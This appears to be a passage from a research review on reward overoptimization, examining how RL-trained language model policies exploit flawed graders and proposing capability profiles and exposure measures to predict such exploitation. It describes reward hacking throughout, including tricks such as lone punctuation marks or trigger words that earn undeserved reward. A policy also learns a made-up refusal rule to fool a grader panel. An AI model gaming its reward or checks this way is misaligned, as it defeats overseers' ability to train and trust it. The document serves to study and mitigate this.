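*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the same curve to methods that have no separate grader and adjust the policy directly from a fixed set of human comparisons. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, quality still rose and then fell with distance, and the curve fit the results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Overoptimization can therefore happen when there is no second model to compare with the policy. Smaller policies also relied more on simple features such as length, the opposite of what one would expect if more capable policies always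 exploited more.

A study from September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, replaces the grader's size with the amount of data it learned from. Let M be the number of comparisons in that data, K the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, σ the spread in quality among possible answers, and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true quality can be at most

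σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Both terms limit selection. The best of N random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, so gains grow slowly as the number of answers increases. K limits how selective the policy can be, and M limits how much anyone knows about which answers are good, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds the data term, there is no reliable information to guide further optimization.

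The researchers tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold standard and graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000. When the comparisons were free of noise, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, though ln M fitted nearly as well with the smallest grader. Over that range √(ln M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data increases the leading term by about 40%.

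The formula omits both the policy's ability and the grader's, but this doesn't refute the gap account, because constants fitted separately for each grader could absorb differences in ability. The experiment also used only one policy, so it can't estimate c. It never trained that policy, and only selected answers the grader scored highly or gave them more weight.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each of their flawed graders preferred the worse of two explanations. This selection error was 0.208 for the grader that rewarded naming enough features and 0.504, no better than chance, for the one that checked only the verdict. Together with the direction of the grader's errors and a short pilot run, the selection error predicted what kind of failure would follow, but it didn't reliably predict how much damage would result. The grader with the larger error did less harm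 because the policy learned almost nothing from it.

### Evidence for the gap, and a possible reconciliation

The strongest evidence for the gap account comes from changing the policy while keeping the grader fixed. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader of Raychev and colleagues, larger policies peaked sooner, which the grader account can't explain because the grader was the same. This difference didn't appear in Wang's experiment, possibly because the policies were small and close in size. Wang also cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents sometimes began to exploit a flawed reward abruptly. An experiment with only two policy sizes could easily miss such a threshold.

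The grader was ahead of the policy in all of Wang's cells, but the plateaus still ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. Something other than the grader falling behind must explain that range, so limiting the gap account to cases where the grader is behind would not save it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* suggests how both the policy and the grader could matter. It multiplies how often the starting policy produces a given kind of bad answer by how often the grader accepts it. This product, called exposure, is the rate at which the policy earns undeserved rewards from that kind of answer. In 12 training runs where the policy exploited its grader, the kind of answer it exploited first always had the highest exposure, but had the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The grader's static accuracy was a poor predictor.

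Exploitation also began sooner in proportion to exposure. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps. If u is how often the policy produces the bad answer and F is how often the grader accepts it, then

log t = constant − log u − log F

This has the same form as the equation for the gap account, with equal weights on the policy and the grader, but its terms are narrower. The policy's term measures its tendency to make one kind of mistake, and the grader's term measures its resistance to that mistake, whereas the scalar claim uses a general score for both.

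If this holds more widely, the conflict between the experiments may be smaller than it looks. When two policies make similar mistakes at similar rates, the grader's term would explain most of the variation, which is roughly what Wang found. Policies that differ more, like those of Raychev and colleagues, could reach a grader's weak spots at very different speeds. None of these studies measured both terms across policies of very different ability, so this remains a hypothesis. The exposure experiments also planted the bad answers in a single small policy beforehand, because it almost never produced them on its own. Those answers were crude and skipped the problem altogether, unlike the fluent wrong solutions that fooled Wang's graders.

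The same experiments suggest one way that ability can slow hacking. The policy exploited its graders on hard problems, of which it initially solved about one in six, but never on easy ones, of which it initially solved about three in four. The training algorithm scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, so an accepted bad answer earns more when the grader rejects most of the others than when they are correct and accepted too. A more capable policy would find some of the hard problems easy and so have less to gain from exploiting the grader, which might be why Wang's larger policy usually took longer to fool the same grader.

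## What a multi-dimensional profile of the gap would have to contain

A capability profile is broader than exposure, which concerns a single kind of bad answer. The profile records separate measurements of the policy, the grader and their pairing. These measurements are enough to describe a pair, but predicting how an untrained pair will behave also requires a formula that connects them and a test of whether the formula works.

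### The components

| Component | What the developer measures | Data | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | how often each model solves problems in each domain | held-out problems like those in training | % solved |
| Grading errors | the grader's false acceptances and false rejections | the policy's own answers, with gold labels | % of wrong answers accepted, % of right answers rejected |
| Exploit skill | how often the policy produces a trick and the grader accepts it | samples from the policy, plus an audit of the grader | undeserved rewards per training step |
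| Error overlap | mistakes that both models make, beyond chance | the same questions put to both models | CAPA, at most 1 |
| Access and budget | what the grader can use | the training setup | tokens of reasoning, number of votes, tools and reference answers (yes or no) |
| Training step | when the other measurements took place | saved copies of the policy | step number |

Domain skill determines how many wrong answers the grader has to catch, and the domains have to be narrower than "mathematics".

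A grader's error rates depend on whose answers it judges. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 graders for robots, describes one whose accuracy differed by eight points between recorded and AI-generated video of the same tasks. Error rates measured on a public benchmark may therefore not apply to the policy's answers.

The profile needs separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections because they affect training differently. In one run by Arunkumar and colleagues, the grader checked answers against an outdated set of access rules and underrated them, so the score it gave ended at 0.619. The policy's true score still rose from 0.731 to 0.875, about as high as in training on the true score itself. Training with graders that were too generous lowered the true score.

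A single false acceptance rate can still hide dangerous flaws in a grader if it averages over different kinds of wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments with faulty graders, describes a grader whose false acceptances were triggered by the word "python". Training against that grader cut the share of problems the policy solved on the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. False acceptances triggered by the opening word "Certainly" did less damage, and the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

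*Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers a unit for exploit skill, the expected number of undeserved rewards a trick earns per training step. Before training, the researchers sampled 4,000 answers from the policy to see how often each of 14 known tricks appeared, and tested on 471 problems how often each grader accepted it. Suppose a trick appears in 2% of answers and the grader accepts it 60% of the time. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, the trick would earn about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. In the main experiments, the policy never exploited a trick that started below 1.92 undeserved rewards per step.

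Static accuracy would not have revealed these weaknesses. One grader had a static accuracy of 0.979 and access to the reference answers, yet it accepted a single punctuation mark as a correct solution on 63% of the problems.

Such an audit finds only the tricks on its list. Wan and colleagues recommend also searching for answers that the grader wrongly accepts, because training is a search for high scores. Suppose a grader accepts 15% of wrong answers and its errors are independent. If the policy writes eight wrong answers to a problem, the grader accepts at least one 1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 73% of the time. Real graders tend to judge similar answers the same way, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 15%.

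Error overlap, measured by CAPA, is most useful for a policy and grader that have not yet been run together. Once a developer knows how many of the policy's wrong answers the grader accepts, the overlap adds little to that estimate, but it still helps in choosing a remedy. If the grader accepts a wrong answer on 30% of its votes, and the votes are independent, a majority of nine votes will accept it only about 10% of the time. If the grader shares the policy's misconception, all nine votes will probably be wrong, and a calculator or a grader from another model family would help more.

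The number of votes belongs under access and budget, which can't be inferred from a model's name. Kenton and colleagues sped up hacking by cutting one judge's reasoning, and Elasky and colleagues reversed the ranking of two graders by shortening the prompt. A profile therefore describes a grader in one configuration.

Each measurement also needs to be labeled with its training step, because policies can change quickly. In a run from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the share of answers that used the hack rose from 56.2% to 97.8% over 20 rounds and only 320 sampled answers.

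### A pair with a scalar gap of zero

The hypothetical policy and grader have opposite strengths in mathematics and code, but their scalar gap is zero because their averages are equal. A fuller profile, also hypothetical, shows that the risks differ between the two subjects.

| At step 0 | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the policy solves | 75% | 65% |
| Problems the grader solves | 65% | 75% |
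| Wrong answers the grader accepts | 40% | 15% |
| Right answers the grader rejects | 10% | 10% |
| Undeserved rewards per step from the most rewarding trick | 3.1 | 0.26 |
| Error overlap (CAPA) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Grader's access | no tools, one vote | can run the program, one vote |

Of 100 answers in mathematics, 25 are wrong, and the grader accepts 10 of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers in code, 35 are wrong, but the grader accepts only about 5 of those. About 13% of the answers it rewards in mathematics are wrong, compared with 8% in code, although the policy makes fewer mistakes in mathematics.

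The trick matters more later in training. If the time to exploitation is inversely proportional to exposure, as in the experiments with planted tricks, the policy will exploit the mathematics grader about 12 times sooner than the code grader. In code, the trick may never earn enough rewards to spread. The 1.92 figure comes from one training recipe, so it is only a rough guide here.

The developer could reasonably start training on code with this grader but should change the grader before training on mathematics. With an overlap of 0.45, extra votes would probably repeat the same mistakes, so a tool for checking calculations or a grader from another family would be better.

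### General Scales, a profile for one model at a time

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the nearest existing method, General Scales. It rates questions and models on the same scales, so a model's abilities can be compared directly with what a question demands.

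It uses 18 rubrics, each a written description of how much a question demands of one ability. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability. It also gives each question a separate number for how hard the answer is to guess.

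Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5+. As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 can answer one at level 5. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which together form the ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") battery. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

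To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers run the model on the battery and plot its success rate against the demand level. At each level, they leave out questions that demand more than that level on any other scale, so that a lack of chemistry knowledge doesn't lower a model's logic score. They then fit an S-shaped curve, and the ability is approximately the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

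A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one of 15 models tested, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K problems, which typically demand level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It solved 13.3% of the hard part of OlymMATH, where demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks test mathematics, but their different demand levels explain the model's different scores.

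Subtracting a grader's scores on the 18 abilities from a policy's would give 18 gaps, and the demands of the training problems would indicate which gaps matter. Unlike Elo ratings and factor scores, which can shift when new models enter the comparison, the ability scores stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether demand levels predict success on individual questions. For each model, they trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on the questions' demand levels and scored its forecasts by AUC. Averaged over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones, the AUC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast for every question would give an AUC of 0.5.

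Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for a wider audience, reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B are about 88% accurate on new tasks. That figure may be an AUC, which is not the percentage of forecasts that were correct. The 2025 paper gives AUCs for these two models of 0.882 and 0.870 on familiar kinds of questions, and 0.852 and 0.843 on new tasks.

General Scales does not measure how far a policy exploits its grader, or how a particular policy and grader perform as a pair. Its tests count a right answer as success, and the models have no reason to fool whoever marks it. Zhou and colleagues say that future rubrics should cover propensities and safety. Each ability profile also comes from one model's results alone, so two graders with identical profiles could miss different errors by the same policy.

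Applying the rubrics to grading tasks, where the model decides whether a given answer is right, would cover the difference between solving and judging, but not the missing terms. The battery also has few good questions at level 5 or above. The strongest model Zhou and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o1, so newer models would need harder questions.

### Adding a pairing term

A formula for pairs can start from skills in each domain. Let C be the share of policy i's wrong answers in domain d that grader j rejects. Then

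ln(C / (1 − C)) = q_jd − s_id + x_i·y_j

Here q_jd is the grader's skill in that domain, and s_id is the policy's skill at producing wrong answers that are hard to catch. The last term is a pairing term like the one in multidimensional Elo. Right answers need a second formula of the same form, because a grader can be strict or lenient with both right and wrong answers.

Five policies, five graders and three domains give 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 cells, each with its own rate. Fitting a more detailed formula uses up more of these rates.

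| Formula | Fitted numbers | Cells left over |
|---|---|---|
| One score per model | 9 | 66 |
| One score per model and domain | 27 | 48 |
| The same, plus a pairing term shared by all domains | 34 | 41 |
| A separate number for every cell | 75 | 0 |

One score per model takes 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 numbers, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Separate scores for three domains take 27.

The pairing term has 10 numbers, one for each policy and each grader, but only 7 are free. Doubling every x and halving every y leaves the products unchanged. Adding a constant to every x changes each product by an amount that depends only on the grader, so adjusting the graders' skills can offset it. Adjusting the policies' skills can likewise offset a constant added to every y.

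Using one pairing term for all domains assumes that a grader that misses a policy's errors in mathematics also misses its errors in code. That is plausible if the two models come from the same family and reason in similar ways, but less plausible if they share a specific misconception about probability. A separate pairing term for each domain would use 48 numbers in total and leave 27 cells.

The formula can't be applied to a domain outside the table, because it has no skill values for that domain. A developer could instead measure each model's skill with a separate test and fit only three numbers: a starting level, a weight for the policy's skill, and a weight for the grader's skill. The equation that compares the gap account with the grader account has this form.

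### The test a profile must pass

A formula with 34 parameters will almost always fit 75 cells better than one with 9, so a good fit proves little. A profile is worth using only if it predicts held-out results better than the scalar gap does. Before training starts, the developer has to choose those results, the scoring rule and the margin that counts as better.

The test should hold out pairs, domains and checkpoints. It could set aside 5 of the 25 pairs, chosen so that each policy and each grader appears in exactly one of them, which removes 15 cells and leaves 60 for fitting. The profile must also predict results in a whole held-out domain from separately measured skills, and rates at a later checkpoint, such as step 150, from measurements up to step 50.

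A suitable score is the logarithmic loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability forecast for the actual verdict. If a grader rejects 60% of a policy's wrong answers, a forecast of 60% has a loss of 0.67 and a forecast of 80% has a loss of 0.78. The profile should also predict hacking better than the grader's own error rate does, because Wang's results suggest that a single measurement of the grader may be a better predictor than the gap.

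*Which Loopholes Get Found?* has come closest to running such a test for pairs. It forecast which tricks the policy would exploit. Exposure had an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the grader's acceptance rate alone and 0.847 for the policy's rate of producing the trick alone. Static accuracy, which gives every trick the same score against a given grader, had an AUC of 0.379. On three graders held out from the main analysis, the AUC was 0.995 for exposure and 0.979 for the acceptance rate. The grader's side provides most of the predictive information, but adding the policy's side helps.

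The researchers also repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one of the tricks, after recording which trick they expected the policy to exploit instead. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three of the four runs, and those based on the acceptance rate were correct in none. All these runs used versions of one small policy on mathematics problems, so they don't test new policies or new domains. General Scales passed a test on new tasks and benchmarks, but only for models taken one at a time.

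### Cost, overfitting and missing labels

Building a profile takes much more work than looking up two ratings. With 100 labeled wrong answers per policy and domain, the standard error of a false acceptance rate near 50% is 5 percentage points. Before training, 5 policies and 3 domains would need 1,500 such answers, and all five graders could judge the same ones. Training changes each policy differently depending on its grader, so there are 25 policies after training. Profiling one late checkpoint of each would need 7,500 labels.

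Some components take less compute. The audits in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and the 4,000 samples from the policy were about 5% of the number a single training run produced. Zhou and colleagues' random forest takes four seconds to train for each model, once the questions have been rated. A language model they fine-tuned for the same forecasts took 300 hours and did worse on new tasks.

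Developers can also test models on fewer questions. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat et al., 2025) rated benchmark questions on 16 of the General Scales dimensions and used the ratings to choose a small, varied subset. It predicted models' full scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2%, which is too large to reliably detect a gap of a few points.

The stronger objection is that the pairing term may overfit, because it describes traits that can't be observed directly, and estimating such traits takes a lot of data. Bean and colleagues cite a finding that about 300 models are probably too few to fit the standard model of question difficulty from psychological testing. A table of five policies and five graders can support at most one shared pairing term.

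Adding components does not always improve predictions. Zhou and colleagues found that 11 broad dimensions, or even the 6 most important ones, predicted success about as well as all 19. In Wang's blind test, a measure that had looked better than AUC did not beat it. A developer should therefore start with the grader's error rates on the policy's answers and add another component only if it improves predictions on held-out results.

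The components that need gold labels are hard to measure in the subjects where developers rely most on model graders, such as fiction or long-form advice. One substitute for labels is to construct answers that are certainly wrong. The grader audit in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* needed no new labels because an answer with no content is wrong whatever the problem. This method can test whether a grader accepts crude tricks, but not whether it accepts fluent mistakes.

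Wan and colleagues suggest another substitute, a panel of graders that the policy never trained against. The developer scores the first and last checkpoints with both the training grader and the panel, then divides the rise in the panel's average score by the rise in the training grader's. If the training grader's average rises from 0.60 to 0.85 and the panel's from 0.58 to 0.63, the ratio is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the gain also appears in the panel's scores.

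A policy can fool such a panel too, as happened with the made-up rule for refusing requests. Some human labels are still needed, at least to check the panel.

### Profiles that go out of date

Training against a grader moves the policy towards answers that the grader misjudges, so a profile measured at step 0 becomes less accurate as the risk grows. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy trained against a weak grader that marked answers to medical questions by written criteria. The rate at which the grader gave credit that a stronger reference panel withheld rose by about 25 percentage points, from about 39%.

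The type of exploit can change too. In four runs, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* planted one common trick and another that the grader accepted more often. In three of them, the policy first exploited the common trick, then switched to the other before step 300. Exposure at the start correctly predicted the first exploit but not the switch.

During training, a developer could check a small sample of accepted answers every few dozen steps and redo the full profile only if the false acceptance rate rises clearly above its starting value. Wan and colleagues ask for at least two measurements of the grader's error, one on answers from the first checkpoint and one on answers from the last, using the same labeling method. Comparing the two shows how much the grader deteriorated, but only after the run is over.

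### One number for rules and thresholds

A company rule or a regulation needs a threshold that people can check, and a profile with a dozen entries doesn't provide one. Requiring the grader to be no more than 100 rating points behind the policy is easier, but that requirement would be too strict for some subjects and too lenient for others.

Rules can set thresholds for the profile's entries instead. Suppose developers must replace a grader that accepts more than 30% of wrong answers in any subject. The grader in the invented profile fails this rule because it accepts 40% in mathematics, although its pooled rate of 25% across mathematics and code is under the limit. The result is still a single yes or no, but it is based on the grader's actual errors instead of its general ability.

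Such a rule needs a margin for measurement error. With 100 wrong answers, a measured rate of 28% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true rate could easily be above 30%. The rule could require the upper end of the 95% interval to be below the threshold, which would also give developers a reason to collect more labels.

### When one number is enough

A single number is often enough when the developer uses a grader to select answers, not to train on its scores. Wan and colleagues distinguish between uses where the candidates come from a search for high scores and uses where they don't. When a grader ranks finished models or filters a fixed set of examples, nothing steers the candidates towards its mistakes, so average accuracy is a reasonable guide. Filtering still needs separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections, since a false acceptance puts a bad example into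 the training data. When the score is a training reward, a rare weakness in the grader can ruin the result even if its average accuracy is high.

In training, one number can be enough if the pairing of policy and grader hardly matters. A developer with one policy, one kind of task and several graders from one family can usually rank the graders by a single measure of quality, such as AUC on the policy's answers. If the developer also changes the policy, the four-cell check on two policies and two graders can show whether the ranking is likely to hold. In the experiments with written grading criteria, undeserved credit rose by about the same amount for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so knowing the policy's size would have added almost nothing for that grader and task.

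One number is also enough for a grader with almost no weaknesses that the policy can reach. The extreme case is a formal proof checker without bugs. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, one grader accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of the problems, and no policy exploited it in any run. The paper audited another grader but did not train against it, because its exposure would have stayed below 0.17 undeserved rewards per step.

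In all of these cases, the useful number measures the grader's errors on a particular kind of answer, not the difference between two general scores. The scalar gap can still help a developer decide which planned runs to audit first, since comparing two published ratings takes almost no effort. A developer could justify replacing the audit with the gap only if the gap had predicted held-out results about as well as the profile did for the same kind of task, models and training recipe.
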